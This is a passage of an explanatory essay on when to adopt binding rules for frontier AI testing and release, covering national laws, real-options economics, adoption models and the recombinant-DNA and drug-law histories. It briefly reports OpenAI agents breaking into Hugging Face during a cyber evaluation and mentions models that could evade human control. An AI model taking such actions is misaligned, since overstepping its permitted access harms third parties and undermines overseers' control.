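# When to adopt the first binding rules on testing and releasing frontier AI models

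## What the first binding rules cover and where they stand

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. At first, companies decided for themselves how to test these models and when to release them. Some governments have since adopted binding rules, which are legal duties that a public authority can enforce. China did so in 2023, the European Union and South Korea in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois later. The United Kingdom and the US federal government have no such rules and rely on voluntary commitments.

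The rules differ a good deal in what they require of companies, and more than two years can pass between the vote on a law and the first day an authority can fine anyone under it. So the first binding rule can reasonably be dated in several ways.

### Frontier models, evaluation and release

Writers use "frontier" in two ways. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops that two Washington research centres held in 2023, distinguish models that surpass what AI could do before from models above some level of risk. The first frontier moves as the field advances, while the second stays fixed and after some years includes models far from the best available. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, uses the risk meaning. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable one that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as designing chemical weapons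 or evading human control.

Neither meaning is easy to put into a statute, because nobody can tell in advance how novel or dangerous a model will be. Legislators mostly use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies. Toner and Fist note that for a given type of model, more computation goes with more capability, that companies can measure computation, and that small firms are exempt automatically because large training runs are expensive. They also expect developers to evade the threshold by how they count their computation, much as many American bank customers split large payments into smaller ones when banks had to report transactions above $10,000. Some legislators use revenue as well. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

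An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Without a law, the company generally starts by writing a safety framework, which lists the dangers it will look for and the level of each at which it will add safeguards or hold the model back. During training or shortly afterwards, staff give the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or answering questions that someone would face in developing a biological weapon. They may run some of these tests with the model's refusals switched off to learn what it could do for a user who got round them. Outside experts, sometimes from a government institute, may get temporary access. The company then compares the results with the levels in its framework, picks safeguards, releases the model and publishes a report. The company makes every decision in this process and can rewrite the framework at any time.

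Even a conscientious company can miss some of a model's abilities when testing it before release. Anderljung and colleagues want testing to continue after release because researchers have regularly found new abilities in finished models by training them a little further, giving them tools or wording requests better.

Release means making the model available outside the company, to selected partners or to the public. A model can cause harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that the break-in happened during a cyber evaluation. A rule that applies only to release would not have covered this incident.

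### Four strengths of rule

Disclosure rules are the lightest type of binding rule. Developers must publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model. California's law, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days according to The Paypers.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, whether or not the providers want to know the results. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The company still runs the tests and interprets the results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter to European leaders whose signatories object that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves.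 They argue that the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations.

Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the American rules. The auditor checks whether the company complied with its duties, but the company still decides whether to launch a model.

Under pre-release approval, a company may not release a model until an authority has agreed. In China, the provider of a generative AI service has to pass a security assessment and register before opening the service to the public.

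Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has circulated in Congress. The bill would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. This is a power to stop a model rather than to approve it, so a company could release its model unless the government proved its case in time. An approval rule would instead require the company to satisfy the authority before release. Which side bears the burden of proof matters a great deal when risks are hard to prove or disprove.

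In 2023 Toner and Fist argued that rules giving the government access to information were the most ready to become law. They thought it was premature to require particular tests because no agreed set existed. Developers should first report whatever tests they were running, they argued, and regulators could turn these into requirements over time. The American states have followed roughly that order. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly defends their choice to start with mandated transparency, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. China instead started with approval requirements, and the EU made testing a duty without waiting for an agreed set of tests.

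Which rules came first depends on the kind of duty. China was the first to require approval before release, in August 2023. The EU was the first to require testing, under a law it adopted in 2024 and a duty that applied from August 2025. A duty to publish a safety framework first took effect in California, in January 2026, although European providers already had to keep technical documentation by then. Illinois was the first to require a yearly independent audit, though no developer has yet had to undergo one there.

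Officials in both the EU and South Korea have claimed to be first. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the Act as the "first-ever legal framework on AI", which is true only if China's narrower measures from the year before do not count as a framework. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), published the day the Korean law took effect, reports that South Korean officials called their safety duties for frontier AI a world first. The article contrasts the Korean approach with a European one aimed at particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and health care, but the EU's separate duties for general-purpose models had already applied for more than five months. South Korea may well be the first *country* with a safety duty tied to computing power, since neither the EU nor California is a country, but that is a narrower claim than the headline suggests.

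### Three dates for each rule

A rule is adopted when it becomes law, applies when its duties start, and becomes enforceable when an authority can punish a breach. EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) dates the duties of general-purpose model providers to 2 August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine them to 2 August 2026. In the year between, the Commission could not yet fine providers for breaching their duties. People can therefore cite the 2024 date to show that Europe moved early, or the 2026 date to show that the law has had little effect so far.

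In July 2026 the EU postponed rules in its AI Act on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

The date a law was adopted can be ambiguous. South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. The statute's heading has the January date in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

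The position in early December 2026:

| Jurisdiction | Strength of rule | Adopted | Duties apply from | Breach punishable from | Penalty imposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Pre-release approval for public services | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Yes: local warnings and suspensions of small services |
| European Union | Mandatory testing, with disclosure | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | None reported |
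| South Korea | Risk assessment, with results reported to the ministry | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | Generally not before 22 January 2027 | None reported |
| California | Disclosure | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | None reported |
| New York | Disclosure | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Too early |
| Illinois | Disclosure; independent audit later | By October 2026 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Too early |
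| United Kingdom | None; voluntary testing | – | – | – | No rule to breach |
| US federal government | None; voluntary testing and commitments | – | – | – | No rule to breach |

Governments differ in how soon after adopting their rules they can punish companies for breaking them. The gap was about a month in China and three months in California, and will be about a year in New York. The EU and South Korea, which both claim to have been first, gave companies the longest time before a fine. The gap was a little over two years in the EU and will be at least two in South Korea.

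The lack of fines in Europe is weak evidence about how the law will work, because at the start of December the Commission had held the power to impose them for only four months. It has begun to use its milder tools. Uuk reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed in response. The signatories of the open letter want the Commission to follow up with its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

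### South Korea: a high threshold and a period without fines

South Korea's law is the clearest case of a rule that is in force but covers almost no models. Its safety duties start at 10^26 operations of training computation. A data-centre chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years for that, and a hundred thousand such chips at full speed would need about twelve days. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials justified the figure by citing international practice. California also uses 10^26, while the EU's threshold is ten times lower. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, also lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights among the criteria. The developer of a covered model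 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and submit the results to the ministry. Jie reported that on the day these duties took effect, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria.

South Korea's penalties are small and, for now, mostly suspended. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and ignoring a corrective order. A frontier developer that neglected its safety duties would therefore be fined only if the ministry investigated, found a breach and ordered a correction, and the developer ignored the order. For at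 least the first year, the ministry is generally deferring both investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. Officials have left room to extend that period.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Frederico Costa of Amazon Web Services said in a speech that guidance should come before enforcement, as 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. He says the year before enforcement gives companies and the state time to make the duties workable, though his company sells AI services. Some Korean legislators already think the law covers too little. In August 2026, ten of them proposed an amendment that would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety, according to 안 (2026)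 in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The Korean ministry says it set its threshold before any model had crossed it, and officials who act that early have to guess. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify the change. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, an early British royal commission thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust from untarred roads. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to remove the dilemma. He advised decision-makers to assume that they would make mistakes, and to prefer choices whose errors they could discover soon and correct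 easily. For frontier AI, that counts against a statute that is hard to amend and against publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

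## How to weigh a rule now against a rule later

Collingridge's advice leaves open how long a government should wait before adopting a rule, but economists have a method for such questions, which they developed for companies' investments. Suppose a company can build a factory this year or next. If it builds now and demand turns out to be weak, it can't get the money back. If it waits, it loses a year's profit but may learn that the factory isn't worth building. Waiting can therefore be better even when the company expects the factory to make money. The value of waiting is what a decision-maker gains by postponing a hard-to-reverse choice until more is known.

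### A law as an investment

Parisi, Fon and Ghei, who study the economics of law, applied this method to legislation in 2004. A legislature can't recover the time and money it spends making a law (a sunk cost) if the law proves useless. The law's benefits are uncertain, because it may not work or circumstances may change. A cost-benefit study can therefore mislead if it compares the law only with having no law, since the legislature could usually wait and pass the same law next year.

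Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* lists four conditions that lead lawmakers to delay in its theoretical model: the costs of making the law are sunk, the legal environment becomes more certain with time, the value of having the rule grows, and the rule's near-term benefits are small. Growing certainty is the most doubtful of these for frontier AI. Researchers may learn a lot about a model in the year after its release, but by then companies have released more capable ones. A legislature that waits a year may therefore understand the best models of that time no better than it understands today's.

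Parisi, Fon and Ghei also extended their model in two ways. In one version, lawmakers can learn by putting the law into effect instead of waiting, which weakens the case for delay. In the other, politicians' own preference for earlier or later results affects the choice.

The harder a rule is to undo, the stronger the method's case for waiting. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* urges American agencies to estimate the value of waiting for far more of their rules. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that agencies have never updated about 67% of US regulations. That is weak evidence that rules are hard to undo, since some of those regulations may simply still work. The 2023 draft federal guidance that the centre was criticising also gives a reason to act sooner, since it says delay may be especially damaging when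 a rule protects against irreversible harm.

*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* argues that waiting gives lawmakers more information in fast-changing fields, but that they should wait less when the law is less precise. A general duty to manage serious risks leaves room to adapt, while a list of required tests can go out of date. The drawback of a vague law is that companies don't know exactly what it requires of them.

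### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A government is considering a rule on testing AI models. It looks two years ahead and values both years equally. It thinks the risk has a 0.3 probability of being serious and is otherwise mild. The rule would avert harm of 100 a year if the risk is serious and 5 a year if it is mild. Setting up the rule costs 20, which can't be recovered if the rule is repealed, and running it costs 20 a year. At the end of the first year, the government learns for certain whether the risk is serious.

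| Choice | Result if the risk is serious | Result if it is mild | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and keep the rule | 2 × (100 − 20) − 20 = 140 | 2 × (5 − 20) − 20 = −50 | 0.3 × 140 − 0.7 × 50 = 7 |
| Wait a year, adopt only if serious | 100 − 20 − 20 = 60 | 0 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 |
| Adopt now, repeal if mild | 140 | 5 − 20 − 20 = −35 | 0.3 × 140 − 0.7 × 35 = 17.5 |

A government that compared a permanent rule only with no rule would adopt it, because the rule is worth 7 and having no rule is worth 0. Waiting is worth 11 more than adopting the permanent rule now, mainly because the government avoids a loss of 50 in the mild case, which is also more likely.

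If the government can repeal the rule, waiting loses almost all of this advantage. Compared with waiting, adopting now gains a year of protection worth 80 if the risk is serious, which has a probability of 0.3, and loses 35 if the risk is mild, which has a probability of 0.7. The expected gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24 and the expected loss is 0.7 × 35 = 24.5, so waiting is better by 0.5. This difference would be the same over ten years as over two, because from the second year onwards the government has the rule if the risk is serious and no rule if it is mild, whichever choice it made.

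The sunk cost of setting up the rule determines which option is better. If set-up cost nothing, a repealable rule would yield 37.5 and waiting would yield 24. Waiting is better only when the set-up cost is above about 19.

The option to repeal a rule can also make uncertainty about its results a reason to favor it. Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, an advocate of the method quoted by the Center for Growth and Opportunity, argues that an agency choosing between two reversible policies with the same expected benefit should prefer the one with more variable results, because it can keep the policy if it goes well and repeal it if it doesn't. In the example, the option to repeal adds 10.5 to the rule's value, because it avoids a second-year loss of 15 with probability 0.7.

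Legislators can make repeal the default by adding a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless they renew it. Gersen's work on temporary legislation examines the measures the United States adopted after the September 2001 attacks as a response to newly recognised risks. The Patriot Act, passed at that time, was due to expire in 2005, but Congress extended it several times. A government should therefore count on the 17.5 only if it expects its legislature to let a useless rule lapse.

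#### If a year may not bring an answer

Suppose now that the government learns the answer during the year only with probability q. If it waits and still doesn't know, it shouldn't adopt the rule for the one remaining year, because the rule would avert harm of 33.5 on average (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 5) and cost 40. Waiting therefore yields 18 with probability q and nothing otherwise, or 18q on average. The permanent rule still yields 7, so waiting is better only if q is above 7/18, or about 0.39.

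If a government adopts a repealable rule now and gets no answer, it keeps the rule, because in the second year the rule averts 33.5 on average for a running cost of 20. Adopting the rule now has a value of 7 + 10.5q, where q is the probability of getting an answer, while waiting has a value of 18q. Waiting is therefore better only if q is above about 0.93, which means the government must be nearly sure of getting an answer.

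#### If the first year is the dangerous one

Waiting can be the worse choice even when it is certain to reveal whether the risk is serious, because harm can occur in the meantime. Let q be 1 again, and let H be the harm that the rule would avert in the first year if the risk is serious. A permanent rule then yields 0.3 × (H + 100) + 0.7 × 10 − 60, or 0.3H − 23. This exceeds the 18 from waiting when H is above about 137. A repealable rule beats waiting when H is above about 102, barely more than the 100 in the original example.

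The example has so far assumed that the rule takes effect on the day it is adopted. If companies instead need a year to prepare, a government that waits a year to learn how serious the risk is gets no protection within the two years, so waiting is worth nothing. A government that adopts the rule now spends 20 on setting it up and can repeal it before it takes effect if the risk is mild. Its expected net benefit is 0.3 × 80 − 20 = 4. A long lead time is therefore a reason to adopt the rule early, provided that lawmakers actually review it before it takes effect.

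#### If a lighter rule can bring the answer

Finally, suppose that q is only 0.3. Waiting yields 5.4, a permanent rule 7 and a repealable rule 10.15. The government could instead adopt a disclosure rule, which costs 6 for the year. This rule averts no harm itself, but it makes companies report enough for the government to learn for certain whether the risk is serious. The government then adopts the full rule in the second year only if it is, and expects 18 − 6 = 12. This is more than any of the alternatives yields, including adopting the disclosure rule and the repealable rule together, which would yield 17.5 − 6 = 11.5.

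Parisi, Fon and Ghei's extension applies here because the government learns by enacting a rule. But the result depends on how much it learns. If the reports settled the question with probability 0.6, disclosure first would yield 18 × 0.6 − 6 = 4.8, and the government would do much better with a repealable rule straight away. At a cost of 6, the reports have to settle the question with a probability of about 0.9 to be worth waiting for.

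### Politicians and companies have their own interests in timing

The government in the example wants the best result for everyone. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, point out that the date of a law also determines how its costs and benefits fall on different groups, and argue that the timing can matter as much as the law's content. They think timing rules, which are constitutional and legislative limits on when lawmakers and regulators may act, help against self-interested officials and flawed legislative deliberation. For example, a required delay between two votes on a bill makes it harder to rush a law through after an accident.

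In the example, a legislator who faces an election in a year and counts only that year would reject the rule, since it averts 33.5 on average and costs 40. Over two years it would have been worth 7. The same legislator might vote for a law whose duties start after the election, because the credit would come before the costs. Gersen and Posner's argument is therefore a reason to be suspicious of some delays built into laws, as well as some delays in passing them.

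Companies usually know more about their models than governments do. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* analyses an adviser who controls the information and wants the decision-maker to act late, as firms often want their regulators to. What the adviser discloses changes what the decision-maker believes now, and the prospect of further disclosures makes waiting more attractive. A company can therefore delay a rule by withholding information or by promising more of it later, which in the example means promising the government a high q.

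Companies can also make it harder to intervene later. Research described by Bocconi University gives the example of two companies that integrate their platforms after a merger, so that a regulator can't easily separate them. The more freely companies can do this, the stronger the case for acting beforehand.

But announcing a date in advance can make people prepare. In Fagan and Khan's model, lawmakers announce when a protective measure will start, and citizens then decide how much to spend on precautions that make it more effective. They spend less if the start is later, because the crisis may come first. The best date is therefore earlier than it would be if citizens didn't respond, although lawmakers who move too soon may spend money on a crisis that never arrives. Fagan and Khan assume that lawmakers and citizens want the same thing. That assumption fits a town waiting for a sea wall better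 than it fits an AI developer, which may spend its money lobbying against the rule instead.

### Three models of AI itself

Three economic models deal directly with AI or similarly uncertain technologies. They concern how fast society should develop and adopt the technology, not when to pass a law. They are still useful here because they differ in how people discover harm, and the example above showed that much depends on this.

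#### Acemoglu and Lensman: adopt gradually while time brings evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose many sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful, and if it is, a disaster reveals this at a random time. From then on, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to its capability, and some sectors can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it considers one.

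A planner acting for society moves a sector to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss. That loss is the current chance of a disaster, multiplied by the chance that the sector couldn't switch back and by the value of all the output lost and damage suffered afterwards. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up only when society is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

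Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, the disaster comes after twenty years on average. Half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

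A better technology can call for slower adoption, odd as that seems, because the potential damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Also, most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of them.

The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4%. At that rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year is worth about 71 times its first-year amount, and one that grows by 3.8% is worth about 500 times. The figures therefore illustrate a mechanism but are poor guides to policy. Learning is also slow under these assumptions. One year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is harmful from 20% to about 19%, and twenty years without one lower it to about 8%.

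Left alone, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order if the uses most dangerous to the public are the least dangerous to the companies. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption but can't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can always improve on leaving companies alone by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting the other sectors choose freely.

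#### Gans: harm that appears only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption might in practice bring more information, or more risk. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, and that they are more likely to discover them the more they use it.

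Another invented example shows the effect of being able to learn and reverse course. Full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 a year for two years, with no discounting. If AI is harmful, it also does damage of 3 a year. When nobody can learn whether it is harmful, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below one third. The threshold rises to one half if a year of full use reveals whether AI is harmful and society can then withdraw it. For example, at a probability of harm of 0.4, the first year brings an average loss of 0.2 (1 − 0.4 × 3). The second brings an average gain of 0.6, because there is a 0.6 probability that AI is safe and stays in use. The average net benefit over the two years is therefore 0.4.

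If society can't withdraw AI, partial use is often best under the same assumptions. Suppose the chance of discovering any harm in the first year is proportional to the scale of use, so that using AI at half its possible scale gives a one-half chance. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 0.3 would use AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn from using it, but the chance to learn leads the planner to limit first-year use to about 58% of the possible scale. A planner who puts the probability at 0.34 would reject AI if there were nothing to learn, but tries it at about 49% because use can reveal harm. Above roughly 0.38, the planner doesn't try it at all.

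Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", where researchers can find the harm without releasing anything. If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning this way is a reason to delay it. He thinks lab learning works best when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as drugs and building materials do. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product, as students may when AI can write their essays.

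Testers can find out whether a frontier model gives useful help with a biological weapon before anyone outside the company uses it, but they can't learn how it will affect schools that way. Frontier laws mostly target dangers closer to the testable kind, which weakens the argument that governments need wide release to learn. But Gans also assumes that the only drawback of learning in the lab is the time it takes. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that testing the most capable models can itself do harm.

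#### Koh and Sanguanmoo: a limit against weak optimism

In both of these models, everyone sees the same evidence. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) assumes instead that the developer learns in private, and that the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. Nobody can undo development. Given the same beliefs about safety, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator and often further, for instance because other people bear part of the harm. The regulator looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

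That policy consists of a fixed fee and a hard limit. The developer pays the fee to take part and has to stop developing the technology at the limit. Because the developer pays nothing more as it continues, it responds fully to bad news. If it becomes worried enough to stop before the limit, the regulator would want it to stop too.

The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Some technologies do harm mainly through rare and extreme events, such as a pandemic from an engineered pathogen. As long as no such event occurs, the developer grows slightly more confident. This can be enough for it to continue when the regulator, with the same belief, would stop.

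A simple example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose each unit of development brings the developer a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 1 if it is harmful. Society has the same gains and losses, but if the technology is harmful, society also loses 0.01 times the square of the number of units. Once the developer thinks the technology has a 51% chance of being safe, it expects to gain 0.02 per unit and wants to continue for as long as it can. For society, the best stopping point is about 2 units. At 100 units, society expects to lose 47, and the expected loss grows with each further unit.

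The drawback of a hard limit is that it also stops a developer whose confidence is well founded. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept this because their regulator can't tell strong evidence of safety from weak. If the regulator learns too, the best policy is to move the limit as its own beliefs change, without relying on the developer's. A government therefore needs its own experts to relax the limit when the evidence supports it, and without them it has to keep the limit it first guessed.

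### What carries over to the date of a law

Parisi, Fon and Ghei assume that a law is hard to undo, so in their model a cautious government waits to pass one and leaves companies free for longer. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume that adopting the technology is hard to undo, so a cautious society holds companies back. Since companies in their model move too fast on their own, somebody needs the legal power to restrain them. A government therefore can't cite the benefits of learning before adoption as a reason to have no law, unless it expects companies to hold back voluntarily. Not every early law would help, though, because a company that only has to disclose its test results can release its models as quickly as before.

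The assumptions about learning carry over more directly. An official who proposes to wait a year should be able to say what evidence the year will bring and who will see it. If the danger shows up in tests, the developer may know about it while the government doesn't, and requiring developers to share results could raise q a great deal. If it shows up only in use, incident reports matter more. A year in which nothing goes wrong is weak evidence of safety under either Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers or Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument, particularly when the feared event is rare and the models in use at the end of the year are more capable than those at the start.

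Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the computation used in training as one possible measure of how far development has gone. Existing laws let a company continue after it crosses a compute threshold, but a company that reached Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit would have to stop until the regulator had learned enough to move the limit.

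## Two older decisions on timing: gene splicing and drug approval

Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator sets a strict limit and adjusts that limit as it learns. American scientists and officials did something close to that with gene splicing in the 1970s, while Congress debated a law but never passed one. Congress twice let a drug bill stall, then passed a version of it after a disaster.

### A pause that turned into rules

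In 1972 biologists first reported a way to move genes between species. The method is to cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA with an enzyme, add a piece of DNA from another organism, and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the new gene whenever it divides. The combined DNA is called recombinant DNA. Biologists usually used *E. coli* as the bacterium. Some of its strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, so scientists feared that a harmful gene could spread.

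In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second would put DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, into carriers that copy themselves (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The scientists acknowledged that the risks were potential, not demonstrated. Nobody could punish a scientist who ignored the request, but every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

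The pause ended in February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that would be strictest at the start. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench, while at the highest they worked behind air locks and showered on leaving. Scientists were still to put off some experiments, such as copying toxin genes. The meeting also backed the newer idea of using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory.

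The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted these terms as interim rules for federally supported laboratories (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Fredrickson became director of the NIH later in 1975, and in June 1976 he issued detailed guidelines based on the Asilomar terms.

The guidelines at first bound only researchers with NIH money, but other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grants. The guidelines then covered most of the field, because the government paid for most of the research. LeRoy Walters, a member of the NIH committee, explains in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that researchers who broke the guidelines risked losing their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, tried the technique on two patients abroad without authorisation. The NIH penalised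 his current grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years.

In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson explains why he issued the guidelines before completing an environmental review that could have taken years. He says scientists were starting to depart from the voluntary Asilomar agreement, and some towns were threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves. He was defending his own decision, but if he was right, voluntary restraint had begun to weaken within two years of the first call for a pause.

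### One city passed a law and Congress didn't

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, was among the places that acted. In July 1976 its council voted 5–4 to halt the more dangerous experiments for three months, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the halt by another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the review board the city set up. Its members included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

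The council agreed unanimously in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH rules to everyone in the city, including private companies. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratories. The ordinance banned the most hazardous class of experiment. It adopted future NIH amendments automatically, but if the NIH lowered the precautions required for an experiment, a city committee had to approve that experiment.

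In the same year a committee of federal agencies recommended a national law to cover private industry. Fredrickson counts 12 bills introduced in the two-year Congress, and Talbot counts 16 in 1977 alone. The proposals ranged from licences for laboratories to a complete halt until someone had assessed the risk (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Two major bills got through committee, but neither chamber debated any of them on the floor. Supporters of legislation disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones, and scientists lobbied hard against the bills. In 1980 a senator proposed only that companies outside the guidelines notify the government of their work, and Congress didn't act on that either. Companies were mostly following the guidelines voluntarily.

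### What scientists learned while Congress waited

Reassuring evidence had also begun to arrive. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA couldn't make it cause disease. But Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who wrote the first guidelines hadn't consulted specialists in infection, who had a better sense of how unlikely an epidemic was. So the delay produced some of this knowledge only by giving people time to ask the right experts, which they could have done in 1975.

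Other questions did need new experiments. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported tests of DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents. A thousandth of a microgram or less could infect mice when injected, but mice that ate microgram quantities didn't become infected. This made infection through the gut look less likely, though the mice in this test ate the viral DNA itself, not bacteria carrying it. Opponents of the research went to court to block a government study of the risks, and lost in 1978. Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar rules had made the risks harder to determine by restricting the experiments that could have revealed them.

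The NIH was slow to act on what it learned. Fredrickson says it was clear within six months that the guidelines needed revising, but they barely changed for two and a half years, partly because nobody had written a procedure for changing them. The December 1978 version added one and lowered many of the requirements. After that, Talbot reports, the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. By July 1981 it had exempted research with K-12, which scientists used in about 80% of all studies. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 the committee voted 17–3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

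Walters estimates that the episode set the research back by two or three years at most. The agency took two and a half years to loosen its own guidelines, so Congress could easily have taken longer to loosen a statute. That supports Congress's decision to wait, but only because federally funded scientists were already under enforceable conditions. Companies outside places like Cambridge were not. Their compliance is weaker evidence that voluntary rules suffice, because the feared hazards never appeared, so nobody found out what a serious breach would have done.

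### Two drug laws after two disasters

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing anyone that it was safe. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the government inspect and remove products already on the market (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). As an example of the penalties, Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* reports that Clark Stanley paid a $20 fine after his "snake oil" turned out to be mainly mineral oil.

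In 1933 the Roosevelt administration backed a stronger bill, aimed largely at false claims and dangerous products. Manufacturers fought it, and Congress still hadn't passed it in 1937, when the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The company checked the flavour but not the safety, because no law required safety testing. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

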